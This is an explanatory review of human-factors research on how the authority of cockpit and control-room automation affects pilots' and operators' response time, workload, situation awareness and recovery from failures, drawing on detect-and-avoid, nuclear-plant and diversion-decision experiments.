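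In the earlier experiment, Fern and colleagues tested each display both within the main map and controls and on a separate screen. When the advanced display was built into the main map and controls, its recommendation loaded automatically, and pilots sent their first manoeuvre 5.51 seconds after starting to enter it, compared with 17.11 seconds for the basic version. When the advanced display was on a separate screen, pilots had to enter the same kind of recommendation themselves and were not significantly faster than with the basic version. This suggests that much of the time saved on the first manoeuvre came from preloading. The guidance seems to have helped too, since the advanced display shortened the time to the final manoeuvre overall, with no significant difference between the two locations.

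The evidence on bands is clearer. Monk and Roberts explain that no display in the experiment by Mueller and colleagues was linked to the controls, so pilots had to enter every manoeuvre by hand. Their faster responses with bands must therefore have come from the guidance.

None of these experiments compared authority properly, which would require testing a command and a set of bands, each with and without a link to the controls. *User Evaluation by Remote Pilots of Two Types of Detect-and-Avoid Systems* (Stroeve, Tanevska and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of guidance but did not measure response times. Nine professional remote pilots watched videos of bands and of a system that advised a single route. Eight preferred the route and one had no preference. The pilots did not fly, and in the videos a simulated pilot followed either kind of guidance within one second. The route system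 also used both aircraft's intended routes, which the bands did not, so the pilots may have preferred it for its better information rather than its greater authority.

### When the system also acts

Automation that acts without the pilot can eliminate the pilot's part of the response time, but it may still act later than the pilot would have. *Detect and Avoid (DAA) Automation Maneuver Study* (Bartik, Darrah and colleagues, 2017) tested such a system for the US Air Force with 22 pilots, who each flew six six-minute trials. Their displays marked safe and unsafe manoeuvres, and if a pilot did not resolve the conflict, a countdown ran and the software took control. It took over to prevent a loss of well clear in half the trials, and in the other half it waited until it had to prevent a near collision (within about 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically).

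The pilots manoeuvred significantly earlier than the software, although the software chose the same direction as the pilots in five of the six types of encounter. One pilot wrote that it "made good decisions about how to maneuver, just not timely". The software acted late because it waited for the conflict to reach a set threshold, not because it was slow to calculate; it updated its solutions every second. When a system acts by itself, whether it is a drone's software or an airliner's autopilot flying a resolution advisory, its response time depends largely on when its designers allow it to start.

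Having the automation take over earlier did not significantly change how often pilots lost well clear, which happened in 13.6% of all trials, or about 18 out of 132. When pilots did lose well clear, the aircraft regained separation sooner with the earlier takeover. That result rests on few cases, but it is consistent with how the system works. Because it steps in only after a pilot has been slow, it mainly affects the slowest responses and makes little difference when the pilot has already turned away.

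Even so, twelve of the twenty pilots who stated a preference chose the later takeover. The pilots also asked to see the software's planned manoeuvre and to have a button that would start it before the countdown ended. In a traffic conflict, this button would let a pilot who agrees with the software act at once. The Cranfield pilots who worked with the automatic checklist wanted a similar button.

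### How more authority can slow a reaction

Automating one task can also affect how quickly a pilot responds to another. In Hancock's weapon-release experiment, pilots had to correct abnormal readings on five lights and four gauges while they flew and attacked targets. Under partial automation, the computer found the target and selected the weapon, and the pilot released it. Under full automation, the computer also released the weapon. The pilots flew and monitored the lights and gauges manually throughout.

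The pilots had less to do under full automation, but they took longer to respond to the lights and gauges than under partial automation, averaging 3.81 seconds rather than 3.28. That difference was statistically significant, although neither time differed significantly from the manual trials. The pilots followed the flight path most accurately under full automation.

A likely explanation is that full automation replaced a brief action with continuous watching. A pilot who releases the weapon has finished with that target and can look back at the gauges. Under full automation, Hancock told the pilots that they would have to report how many targets the system had destroyed correctly, so they had to follow each attack to the end and remember the count. This counting task, which had no equivalent under partial automation, may have caused the delay. But pilots who remain responsible for an automatic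 system have to check its results somehow. Each pilot completed only one six-minute trial of each kind, so the half-second difference is better evidence that such a delay can occur than of its usual size.

More authority can slow the response to the conflict itself when the automation does not do what the pilot expects. A pilot who expects the system to act may wait for it, as one Cranfield pilot did when a countdown reached zero and nothing happened. If the automation misses a conflict and gives no alert, the pilot has only raw data to work from. In the invented example, responding from raw data takes 34 of the 40 seconds available, even if the pilot does not wait for the automation.

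A command can also slow the response when the pilot doubts it. Suppose the pilot in the example spends six seconds checking the command, rejects it, and then takes the same eight seconds to choose a manoeuvre as after a status message. The response now takes 25 seconds instead of 12, three seconds longer than if the computer had only called "traffic".

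## What happens to the pilot's situation awareness?

Pilots usually know less about a situation when automation chooses or acts for them, but their awareness does not fall steadily with each increase in the automation's authority. Automation that only gathers information can improve awareness. Automating a choice can also improve it, if making that choice took attention the pilot needed elsewhere.

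In the traffic conflict, a command saves the seconds the pilot would have spent working out where the other aircraft was going and what other maneuvers would avoid it.

### The aircraft, its surroundings and the automation

A pilot can know one part of the situation well and another badly. Awareness of the aircraft covers its speed, altitude, fuel and the condition of its systems. Awareness of the surroundings covers traffic, terrain and weather. Awareness of the automation means knowing what it is doing and will do next. If the computer starts a descent without notice, the pilot may know the exact rate of descent but not where other aircraft are or when the computer will level off.

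Much of the trouble with the automation itself concerns modes, the settings that determine how an autopilot interprets an instruction. Endsley, in *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, lists the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 on approach to Strasbourg as a possible mode error, in which the crew may have entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute instead of an angle of 3.3 degrees. The pilots could have known their altitude and position and still been wrong about what they had told the autopilot to do.

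The 1995 crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, involved all three kinds of awareness. According to Endsley, the crew accepted a late change of runway and tried to fly directly to the Rozo beacon, which their map labelled "R". In the flight management system's database, "R" meant a different beacon, Romeo, near Bogotá, so the aircraft banked left, away from Cali. The crew took more than a minute to notice that they were off course. They spent several minutes working out what had happened and turned back, but kept descending and hit a mountain.

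The crew at Cali knew their altitude, but Endsley found no sign that they knew how close the ground was. Their display showed the route clearly on a map, but it did not show the terrain or give a direct view of the vertical path. Endsley calls this good "local" awareness, which serves one goal, with poor "global" awareness, which a pilot needs to see that another goal has become more urgent. For this crew, climbing had become more important than getting back on course.

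### How pilots lose track

Pilots flying by hand have to check altitude and speed every few seconds because their next control input depends on what they see. When the autopilot is flying, they can skip a check and usually nothing happens, so they tend to look less often. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) cites evidence that people detect changes faster and more reliably when they control a process than when they only monitor it.

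Automation can also remove signs of trouble that a pilot would otherwise notice. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 over the Pacific on which one engine gradually failed. The autopilot kept correcting for the loss of thrust, which hid the problem from the crew. The aircraft eventually stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. A pilot holding the controls would probably have felt the growing pull to one side.

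Pilots may also remember less about their options when automation chooses for them, because people generally remember an answer better if they produced it themselves than if they read it (the generation effect). In the traffic conflict, a pilot who compared a climb with a descent may remember that a climb was possible but led towards a thunderstorm. If the other aircraft then starts to descend too, that pilot already has an alternative in mind, while a pilot who only heard "descend" has to look for one.

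In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested how people perform after automation fails. Participants made navigation decisions for car journeys, rather than flights, with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend or make a choice. When the system failed, participants with low situation awareness took longer to decide, so they had worse return-to-manual performance, which is how well they did the task on their own.

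How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they kept over the decisions. Those using the automation could still report the basic facts but understood them less well, so inattention is an unlikely explanation. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from actively working on a problem to passively receiving an answer.

### When giving up the choice improves understanding

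A later experiment found almost the opposite. Kaber and Endsley described it in 1997, and *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) reported it in full. Thirty university students watched coloured boxes move towards the centre of a screen at different speeds. They earned points for eliminating boxes and lost points for any that reached the centre. There were too many boxes to eliminate them all, so the student or the automation had to set priorities.

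The researchers divided this work into monitoring the display, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. They assigned each part to the person, the computer or both. The resulting ten levels differ from Sheridan and Verplank's. The table omits monitoring because the person and the computer shared it at every level except the first, where the person did it alone, and the last, where the computer did.

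| Level | Generates options | Selects | Carries out | Understanding of the situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Lower |
| 2. Action support | Person | Person | Both | Lower |
| 3. Batch processing | Person | Person | Computer | Lower |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Person | Both | Lower |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Person | Computer | Lower |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Higher |
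| 7. Rigid system | Computer | Person | Computer | Lower |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Computer | Computer | Higher |
| 9. Supervisory control | Computer | Computer | Computer | Higher |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Higher |

The students answered SAGAT questions during three freezes in each of two ten-minute trials. At all four levels where the computer made the selection or shared in it, they better understood priorities and which tasks were complete. Level of automation had no significant effect on how well they perceived the boxes or predicted what would happen next. Kaber and Endsley attribute the better understanding to the lighter workload, since students who had to select every box themselves had less time to take in the rest of the screen.

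Automating the choice helped here but not in the navigation experiment, probably because the students had many small choices to make at once, so handing them over freed a lot of attention. In the navigation task, the decision was most of the work, and someone who no longer had to think about it had little else to understand. A command might similarly help a pilot on a busy approach keep track of the terrain, but do little for a pilot in quiet cruise who had attention to spare.

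The result may not extend to long flights. Watching full automation for ten minutes is easier than watching it for five hours, and the students could see everything that mattered on one screen.

Good understanding also did not guarantee a quick recovery. In two other trials, the automation failed three times, for a minute each. Students were slow to regain control at levels 3 and 8, where they had been lining up boxes in advance for the computer to process. Level 8 was also one of the levels with better understanding. Kaber and Endsley suggest that students who were planning ahead paid less attention to current events, including the failure. Because the researchers measured awareness and recovery in separate trials, the results cannot show what any student knew when the automation failed. But they suggest that a pilot could understand the traffic well and still be slow to take over, for example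 because of being busy with the next part of the route.

### Awareness on the Louisville flights

In the NASA simulation of arrivals into Louisville, Dao, Brandt and colleagues also measured awareness (*Conflict Resolution Automation and Pilot Situation Awareness*). They used SPAM to question the pilots during the flights, asking, for example, how many aircraft would come within ten nautical miles and 2,000 feet in the next five minutes. Seven of the eight pilots followed the procedure well enough for the researchers to use their answers.

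| Who was mainly responsible for avoiding traffic | Average time to answer (seconds) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 13.67 | 84% |
| Controllers | 15.78 | 81% |
| Automation | 16.81 | 79% |

Pilots answered questions significantly faster when they were responsible than when the automation was. The differences in accuracy could be due to chance. Faster answers are a reasonable sign of awareness in this experiment, because pilots' correct answers were about three seconds faster than their wrong ones.

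Dao and colleagues conclude that pilots have better awareness when they stay involved in the decisions. As with workload, however, the loss of the conflict alerts may explain part of the three-second difference between pilot and automation responsibility. About two of those seconds were the difference between pilot and controller responsibility, and the pilots had their alerts in both of those conditions, which suggests that responsibility itself affects awareness. But seven pilots are too few to be confident of this, and the paper reports a significant difference only between pilot and automation responsibility.

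An earlier experiment by the same group, from 2009, is closer to the difference between a command and a suggestion. As Dao and colleagues summarise it, pilots resolved two-minute traffic conflicts in one of three ways:

- In manual trials, they worked out a new route themselves.
- In automated trials, the computer proposed a route, which they could check but not change.
- In interactive trials, the computer proposed a route, which they could accept or revise.

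Awareness was lowest in the automated trials and did not differ between the other two conditions. Pilots received a complete solution in both the automated and the interactive trials, so the recommendation alone does not explain the loss. Being able to revise the route gave them a reason to look at the alternatives. This favours displays that recommend a manoeuvre but also let the pilot try others, although two-minute conflicts provide little evidence about awareness over a whole flight.

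### Gathering information or making decisions

Few experiments with pilots compare all four stages of automation in the same task. Perry, Segall and Kaber (2005), in *Measurement of Situation Awareness Effects of Adaptive Automation*, did so with a simplified air traffic control simulation. The eight participants were acting as controllers, not pilots. They had to land aircraft at two airports without conflicts, and each completed two half-hour trials by hand and two with each kind of automation:

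- For information acquisition, a line swept around the radar screen and briefly displayed each aircraft's route, speed and destination.
- For information analysis, a table listed every aircraft and identified those in conflict.
- For decision making, the computer also recommended how to resolve each conflict.
- For action implementation, the computer took full control of aircraft within 20 nautical miles of the centre of the screen.

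The researchers froze the simulation three times in each trial and asked participants about the three aircraft that mattered most at that moment. They showed participants these aircraft on a map, so the answers depended less on memory than in ordinary SAGAT.

Participants perceived the situation significantly better with automated information acquisition than with any other kind of automation or by hand. The advantage over working by hand shows that less automation does not always mean more awareness. The sweeping line showed participants each aircraft's details, which they otherwise had to request one aircraft at a time.

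The evidence that automated decisions reduce situation awareness is weaker. When Perry and colleagues combined perception, understanding and prediction in one score, participants scored significantly higher with automated information acquisition than with automated action implementation, but not significantly higher than with the other types, including automated decisions. Decision automation seemed to cause more trouble when it switched off. Participants landed more aircraft by hand after automated acquisition or analysis than after automated decisions or actions. The researchers suggest that people who had relied on recommendations needed time to get used to finding conflicts themselves again.

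The automation came on only when participants fell behind on a second task, watching a gauge, and it stayed on longer in the decision-making trials. The scores therefore mix different amounts of manual and automatic work. Perry and colleagues also cite a 2004 experiment by Kaber and Endsley in which awareness was better when automation helped with decisions than when it helped with monitoring or carrying out actions. The task in Perry and colleagues' study was more complex, which may explain the difference. Both results fit the idea that automation improves awareness when it takes over whatever demands most of a person's attention. In the controllers' task, that may have been collecting the data.

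### Knowing what a failure means for the flight

Automation can also manage an airliner's systems, such as its hydraulics and electrical supply. Reitsma (2025) warns in a Delft University of Technology dissertation, *Elevated Levels of Automation for Aircraft System & Flight Plan Management*, that this could leave pilots less aware of the state of these systems and therefore worse at planning the rest of the flight.

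To find out, the Delft researchers built an electronic checklist that carries out many of its own steps. The pilot starts it with a button, much as the Cranfield pilots had wanted, and can stop it at any time. The checklist hides the steps it performs unless the pilot opens the full list, and it leaves irreversible actions to the pilot. Six airline pilots used this checklist, and six used a copy of the Boeing 787's, on which they had to carry out the steps themselves. Each pilot dealt with a generator failure and a hydraulic leak, and had to choose between the planned destination and a closer alternate airport.

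The pilots rated their own awareness on the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which combines ten ratings into one score:

awareness = understanding − (demand on attention − supply of attention).

| Median for each group | Manual checklist | Automated checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness score, generator failure | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Awareness score, hydraulic leak | 21.0 | 16.5 |
| Time to choose an airport, generator failure (seconds) | 475 | 233 |
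| Time to choose an airport, hydraulic leak (seconds) | 329 | 158 |

Awareness scores on SART were lower with the automated checklist after both failures. The differences were not statistically significant, but with six pilots in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real loss. The pilots with the manual checklist were also more experienced, averaging 10,150 hours on the Boeing 737 compared with 6,800. SART is a poor test of knowledge because pilots may not realise what they have missed. A pilot who feels less busy also gets a higher score without knowing any more.

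Pilots chose an airport in about half the time with the automated checklist. The reported p-value of 0.046 for each failure matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.09. The two groups made similar choices. After the hydraulic leak, two of the six pilots in each group diverted to the alternate. After the generator failure, five pilots with the manual checklist and four with the automated one diverted.

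The pilots' explanations of their choices are more revealing than the scores. All the pilots understood the hydraulic leak, but many in both groups did not fully understand the generator failure. The only approach available at the alternate airport relied on area navigation, in which the aircraft's own equipment guides it along a set of coordinates. Some airlines prohibit this type of approach after such a failure. None of the twelve pilots considered whether it was still permitted, not even those whose airline prohibited it.

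Automation cannot have caused that oversight, because the pilots who worked through every step by hand made it too. They learned the generator's state from moving the switches, but not which approaches they could still fly. Reitsma found little sign that the automated checklist made this worse. However, everyone who used it wanted more feedback on what it had done, so they may have been less sure of the systems' state than their choice of airport suggests.

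In the dissertation's other main experiment, 32 airline pilots tested new displays in four scenarios. The displays automated the missing step by translating failures and weather into their effects on the route, for example by colouring the affected airports and airspace. With current displays, pilots often struggled to work out where a weather warning applied, because it arrives as text with a list of coordinates. The new displays drew the area on the map. Pilots made better-informed decisions with them and became more involved in replanning, though they did not necessarily decide faster.

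These displays gathered and analysed information automatically and left the choice to the pilot, but Reitsma reports that pilots sometimes avoided a coloured area or airport without fully understanding why it was marked. Without that understanding, a pilot cannot judge whether the problem is serious enough to rule out an airport that may be the best one left.

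## Do the trade-offs hold across studies and for experts?

The experiments on workload, response time and situation awareness are mostly small, and some of their results conflict. Pooled results show a clear benefit from more automation while it works. They also suggest a disadvantage when it fails, but there is much less evidence for this, and it comes mainly from studies of students. Experiments with professionals have neither confirmed the disadvantage nor ruled it out.

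### The routine–failure trade-off

Suppose two pilots each meet the night-time traffic conflict a hundred times, one with status messages and the other with commands. The equipment works the first ninety-nine times, and the pilot with commands acts sooner and with less effort. The hundredth time, it gives no alert, so both pilots have only raw data. Neither is used to finding a conflict without help, but the pilot with commands is also out of practice at choosing a manoeuvre, which the other pilot has done ninety-nine times.

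In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) compare this pattern to felling trees, where the tallest fall hardest. The lumberjack effect predicts that as the degree of automation rises, people perform better and have less work in routine conditions, but lose situation awareness and perform worse when the automation fails. More automation is not necessarily worse overall, since failures may be very rare.

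### Turning 18 experiments into ranks

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues tested this prediction with a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier research. They found 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. Because few of the original papers reported the size of their effects, the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment from least to most automation, then ranked the same conditions on each outcome. Two conditions tied on an outcome unless the difference between them was statistically significant.

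Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree, from +1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. It compares the conditions two at a time:

τ = (C − D) / √(A × B).

C is the number of pairs in which the condition with more automation also ranks higher on the outcome, and D is the number in which it ranks lower. A is the number of pairs that differ in automation, and B the number that differ on the outcome. An experiment with raw data, a status message and a command message has three pairs, and could come out in any of these ways:

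| Performance, from worst to best | C | D | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data, status, command | 3 | 0 | 3/√(3 × 3) = +1 |
| Raw data, command, status | 2 | 1 | 1/√(3 × 3) = +.33 |
| Raw data and status tied, command best | 2 | 0 | 2/√(3 × 2) = +.82 |
| Command, status, raw data | 0 | 3 | −3/√(3 × 3) = −1 |
| All three tied | 0 | 0 | Counted as 0 |

The researchers then took a simple average of tau across experiments. The table shows the averages and how many experiments were consistent with the lumberjack effect.

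| Outcome | Experiments | Average τ | As predicted | No clear relation | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +.51 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −.34 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Subjective workload | 12 | −.24 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

Only the benefit to routine performance appeared clearly in most of the relevant experiments. For workload and awareness, results were in the predicted direction in half the experiments or fewer. The significance tests were one-sided, with p-values of .031 for return-to-manual performance, .056 for workload and .049 for awareness. Two-sided tests would double these values, leaving none below the usual .05 threshold. The p-value for routine performance was .0005, which would stay well below .05 even when doubled.

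Ranks also leave out the size of an effect. A command that saved half a second and one that saved fourteen would both score +1 against a status message if the differences were significant. The average of −.34 therefore doesn't show how many seconds a pilot would lose after a failure. Small experiments often miss real differences and then count as ties, so some of the experiments with "no clear relation" may have had too few participants. The simple average gives small experiments as much weight as larger ones.

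The situation awareness figure combines SAGAT scores or questionnaires from some experiments with errors from others, such as following wrong advice or missing a problem that the automation did not report. These errors are the usual signs of automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated advice without checking other evidence. A pilot who knew where the other aircraft was, but followed a bad command out of trust, would therefore count as having poor awareness.

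Averages can also hide useful disagreements between studies. For awareness, the car-navigation experiment by Endsley and Kiris scored −.84 and Endsley and Kaber's experiment with coloured boxes scored +.60, so an average of −.29 describes neither result.

Onnasch and colleagues used rank correlations, which can detect that performance after a return to manual control tends to fall as automation rises, but not whether it falls steadily or drops suddenly at one point. They concluded that no middle level of automation is safe, because each increase seems to add some risk, but rank correlations can't establish this.

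### When the system begins to choose

Onnasch and colleagues also looked for a sudden drop. They suspected that the important change was from automation that analyses information to automation that selects an action, or from a status message to a command. In the six of 18 experiments that crossed this boundary, the average tau was +.68 for routine performance and −.90 for return-to-manual performance, compared with +.51 and −.34 overall. They attributed the difference to the generation effect, which they believe supports situation awareness and so helps people take over.

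The −.90 is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured return-to-manual performance. Their values were −.82 and −1. Both used student participants, and two of the meta-analysis's four authors helped run both. Only one of the two found a loss of situation awareness, so their support for the explanation is uneven. The routine figure of +.68 is also slightly uncertain, because the six individual values in the paper average +.74.

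*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) has since compared systems on either side of the boundary in a much larger experiment. In a simulation, 204 students acted as air traffic controllers, 102 with each kind of automation. Each student faced 30 conflicts over three half-hour scenarios, and the automation missed six of them.

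The lower-degree system highlighted every pair of aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude. Some of these pairs would pass safely, so the students had to judge which were real conflicts and then act. The higher-degree system resolved conflicts by itself, sending one aircraft up 1,000 feet. When it missed a conflict, students took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve it than students whose lower-degree system had missed the same one, a difference of a little under half a standard deviation (d = .46). The students with the higher-degree system eventually resolved about as many of the missed conflicts as the other group, and their workload was not significantly lower (p = .08).

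This experiment is better evidence of a delay than the two earlier ones, and it measures the delay in seconds. But the higher-degree system carried out the action as well as choosing it. If it had only told students to send an aircraft up, they would still have had to look at each conflict before acting, and might have lost less time when the system failed. The experiment is therefore evidence that highlighting a problem and solving it have different effects, but it doesn't show how much of that difference a command alone would cause.

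Griffiths and colleagues also found that students were less likely to catch a missed conflict when their workload was higher than usual for them. Each extra point on a ten-point workload scale made them 1.75 times less likely to catch it. Researchers often attribute poor recovery to automation leaving people with too little to do, but in this experiment having too much to do was also a problem.

Newer meta-analyses cover related questions. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) pooled studies of drivers. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) pooled 87 studies and found a moderate association between better awareness and better performance. That fits the idea that losing awareness harms performance, but it does not show that more automation reduces awareness.

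### Do the results apply to professionals?

Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning checked whether the trade-off also appeared in the other four.

| Participants and task | Routine performance | Return-to-manual performance | Subjective workload | Situation awareness |
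|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel routing drones | −.82 | – | – | 0 |
| Military personnel scheduling several drones | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers looking for conflicts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots dealing with icing | +1 | – | – | – |

Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that the lumberjack effect may describe tasks that students can learn in a few hours, but has little support in complex work. The table shows how little support there is, but it is weaker evidence that the effect is absent, because most of the cells are empty and most of the zeros come from small samples. The drone-routing experiment had six participants, and the scheduling experiment had three for each degree of automation. Only the controllers' experiment measured return-to-manual performance, so the meta-analysis contains no evidence on how airline pilots perform after their automation breaks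 down.

Jamieson and Skraaning make the more basic objection that real work may not have a single degree of automation. They cite a report for the FAA on airlines that had taught pilots a fixed hierarchy of automation levels. Several dropped it because pilots can combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and flight management system in ways that fit no simple order. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, their 2018 presentation, describes a similar problem at a simulated nuclear power plant. Experts had classified six realistic scenarios by level of automation. When Jamieson and Skraaning tried to check the classifications against records of what the automatic systems and operators had done, they could justify almost any classification, depending on how they did the calculation.

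This is a good reason not to compare whole cockpits on one scale, but a command still clearly ranks above a status message in the same conflict.

### The stuck valve

The main test with professionals comes from nuclear power. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) used data from eight licensed crews in a full-scale control-room simulator. The crews followed operating procedures by hand and with three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system.

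In each scenario, the crew tested the plant's pressure-relief system by opening and closing a series of valves. One of these valves failed and left a relief valve stuck open. The procedure system could not continue because the plant no longer met the conditions for the next step. The crew had to work out that closing a separate valve would fix this. Two later disturbances made the stuck valve matter again.

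More automation did not significantly change how well or how quickly the crews dealt with the problem, or how much workload they reported. Their situation awareness scores rose with more automation, contrary to the lumberjack effect. But according to the 2018 presentation, the operators rated their cooperation with the automation as worse, and their difficulties with being out of the loop as greater, when it did more. Both differences were statistically significant.

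Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect, mainly because a valve had failed, while the procedure system neither broke down nor gave bad advice. A system that helps crews manage faults might well help them manage this one, and more automation could then help them more. They also pointed out that the experiment did not measure routine performance separately, so it could not show a trade-off between performance in routine work and performance during a failure.

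The awareness measure has a more serious problem. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant measurements had been, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of experts. As Wickens and colleagues note, an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. A pilot could similarly know that the other aircraft's altitude is important without knowing what it is. Operators also gave their ratings at the end, when they might have understood events that had confused them earlier. The rise in these scores is therefore poor evidence that automation improved the crews' awareness while they were dealing with the valve.

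Wickens and colleagues also suspected that eight crews were too few to reveal differences in performance. Jamieson and Skraaning responded by adding data from two more scenarios, and again found no significant effect on response time (p = .78) or task performance (p = .70). This result makes a large effect in this task less likely. Crews who had met one stuck valve might have expected the next, but the later scenarios had not become routine, because crews still varied in whether and how soon they found the solution.

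The stuck valve is harder to classify than either side suggests. Jamieson and Skraaning listed the crews' results under routine performance in their 2018 tables but treated them as performance after a failure in their 2020 paper. From the designers' point of view, the procedure system worked correctly by stopping, but it left the crew with a problem it could not solve.

By one classification, more than half of the 26 automation-related aviation accidents and incidents in a 2019 list involved people who were out of the loop or had lost situation awareness. Experience does not make pilots immune to these problems. But the list leaves out flights on which the same automation prevented an accident, and it cannot show whether the risk rises with the degree of automation.

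### What counts as an automation failure?

The argument about the valve led to a wider exchange in 2024, when a journal published fifteen commentaries on Skraaning and Jamieson's *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*. A narrow definition of automation failure counts only faults in the automation itself, such as a computer that loses power. Under that definition, MCAS did not fail on the 737 MAX, because the software responded to a false sensor reading as its designers had programmed it to. A very broad definition counts any behaviour the user did not expect. That includes MCAS, but also so many other events that an experimenter could call almost any bad result an automation failure.

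Skraaning and Jamieson proposed three kinds of automation failure, which could look like this in the traffic conflict:

- In an elementary failure, a function stops working or gives wrong results because of a fault in its own hardware or programming. For example, the traffic computer loses power and the display goes blank.
- In a systemic failure, the situation or another part of the system causes trouble for automation that is otherwise working. For example, the computer receives a false altitude and commands a descent towards the other aircraft.
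- In a breakdown of human–automation interaction, the design hides or misrepresents what the automation is doing. For example, the computer enters a mode that issues no commands, but the display looks the same as before.

They listed human and organisational mistakes, such as inadequate training, separately. Several commentators objected that these mistakes often result from the automation's design. Cooke wanted to examine failures across the whole system of people and machines (*Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*). For a cockpit, that would include the second pilot and the air traffic controller, either of whom might notice a bad command. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues offered a different classification (*Framing Automation and Human Error*, 2024). They argued that operators care about what the automation does for them and will regard any loss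 of that support as a failure, whichever component caused it.

Their view suits the study of pilots, who have to respond before anyone has investigated the cause of a failure. But experiments still need to distinguish between failures that require different things of a pilot. A blank display shows that the computer has stopped giving guidance, but a false command looks like a correct one, so the pilot has to find a reason to doubt it before looking for another manoeuvre.

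Experiments have mostly tested a narrow range of failures. Kanaan and Donmez sorted 93 failures from experiments on vehicle automation into Skraaning and Jamieson's categories and found that only two experiments had used systemic failures. The return-to-manual figures in the 2014 meta-analysis cover only complete breakdowns, an even narrower range. They measure how people manage without the automation's advice, which may not predict well how pilots respond when the advice is wrong.

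## Why can a command speed action without leading to the best option?

Pilots can follow a command quickly and accurately even when a better option is available. Once given a command, a pilot only has to decide whether there is any reason not to comply, rather than which action is best, and can often do so without looking at the alternatives.

### Speed, compliance and option quality

Response time, compliance (whether the pilot follows the command) and option quality are separate results. A pilot who immediately descends at exactly the displayed rate does perfectly on speed and compliance, even if a climb would have been safer.

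Speed and compliance are easy to measure because a simulator records them. To measure how good an option is, researchers have to work out what would have happened with each alternative, or find a standard that experts accept. Most of the detect-and-avoid experiments used a minimum standard, counting how often the aircraft lost well clear. That identifies bad manoeuvres, but it doesn't distinguish a turn that adds two miles to the flight from one that adds fifteen if both keep the aircraft well clear.

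### A diversion with three airports

Suppose an airliner loses part of its hydraulic system, which helps to work the brakes, and has to land at one of three airports. A computer gives each airport marks out of 100 for flight time, runway and weather, and combines them:

score = 0.4 × flight time + 0.3 × runway + 0.3 × weather.

All the marks and weights here are invented.

| Airport | Flight time | Runway | Weather | Computer's score | Fire cover | Score with fire cover |
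|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 80 | 84 | 20 | 71 |
| B | 70 | 90 | 80 | 79 | 90 | 81 |
| C | 50 | 90 | 90 | 74 | 90 | 77 |

The computer issues a command to divert to airport A. The pilot checks the airport's runway and weather, finds both acceptable, and accepts the command after ten seconds. Airport A is the right choice by the computer's criteria.

However, most of A's fire engines are at an accident on the other side of the airport, which matters to an aircraft that may have brake trouble. The computer has no data on fire cover. If fire cover counts for a fifth of the total score, as in the last column, A drops from first to last and B becomes the best choice.

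A landing at A would probably still end well, so this command is less plainly wrong than one to descend towards another aircraft. That also makes the problem hard to notice, because everything the pilot checks about A looks fine. Comparing all three airports might take the pilot ninety seconds and would give more reason to call each one and ask about anything unusual, though the pilot might still not find out about the fire engines.

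The quality of a command also depends on the goals designers give the computer. If they cut the weight on flight time to 0.2 and raise the other two to 0.4, all three airports score 82. The choice of A therefore depends on how much the designers valued a short flight, and a pilot cannot tell this from the command "divert to A."

A computer can also recommend only the options it evaluates. If a nearby military airfield would accept the aircraft in an emergency but is missing from the database, the computer cannot recommend it. Resolution advisories on airliners are similarly limited to vertical speed, so they cannot include an instruction to turn.

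Finally, the situation can change after the computer has chosen. The wind at A might shift while the aircraft is on its way there. A computer that keeps recalculating may then rank B higher, but this helps only if the computer alerts the pilot or the pilot rechecks a decision that seemed settled.

### An airport that was filling up

*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar decision with 32 professional pilots in a desktop A320 simulator. In one scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before the pilots were due to land there. The computer scored the surrounding airports with a weighted sum, much like the one above, and ranked Hanover first.

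Hanover is the usual alternate for Hamburg and has good ground connections to it. But other flights to Hamburg were also diverting to Hanover, which was running out of room. The computer did not take traffic into account. The researchers had told the pilots that it used only the information in its table of airports, and had encouraged them to consider other factors.

Each pilot used one of four versions of the system. In the table below, "highlights" refers to colours that marked possible problems at each airport.

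| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Chose Berlin |
|---|---|---|
| Information only | 1 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Highlights, from normal flight onwards | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Up to three recommended airports, once the emergency began | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Highlights in normal flight, then recommendations | 3 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

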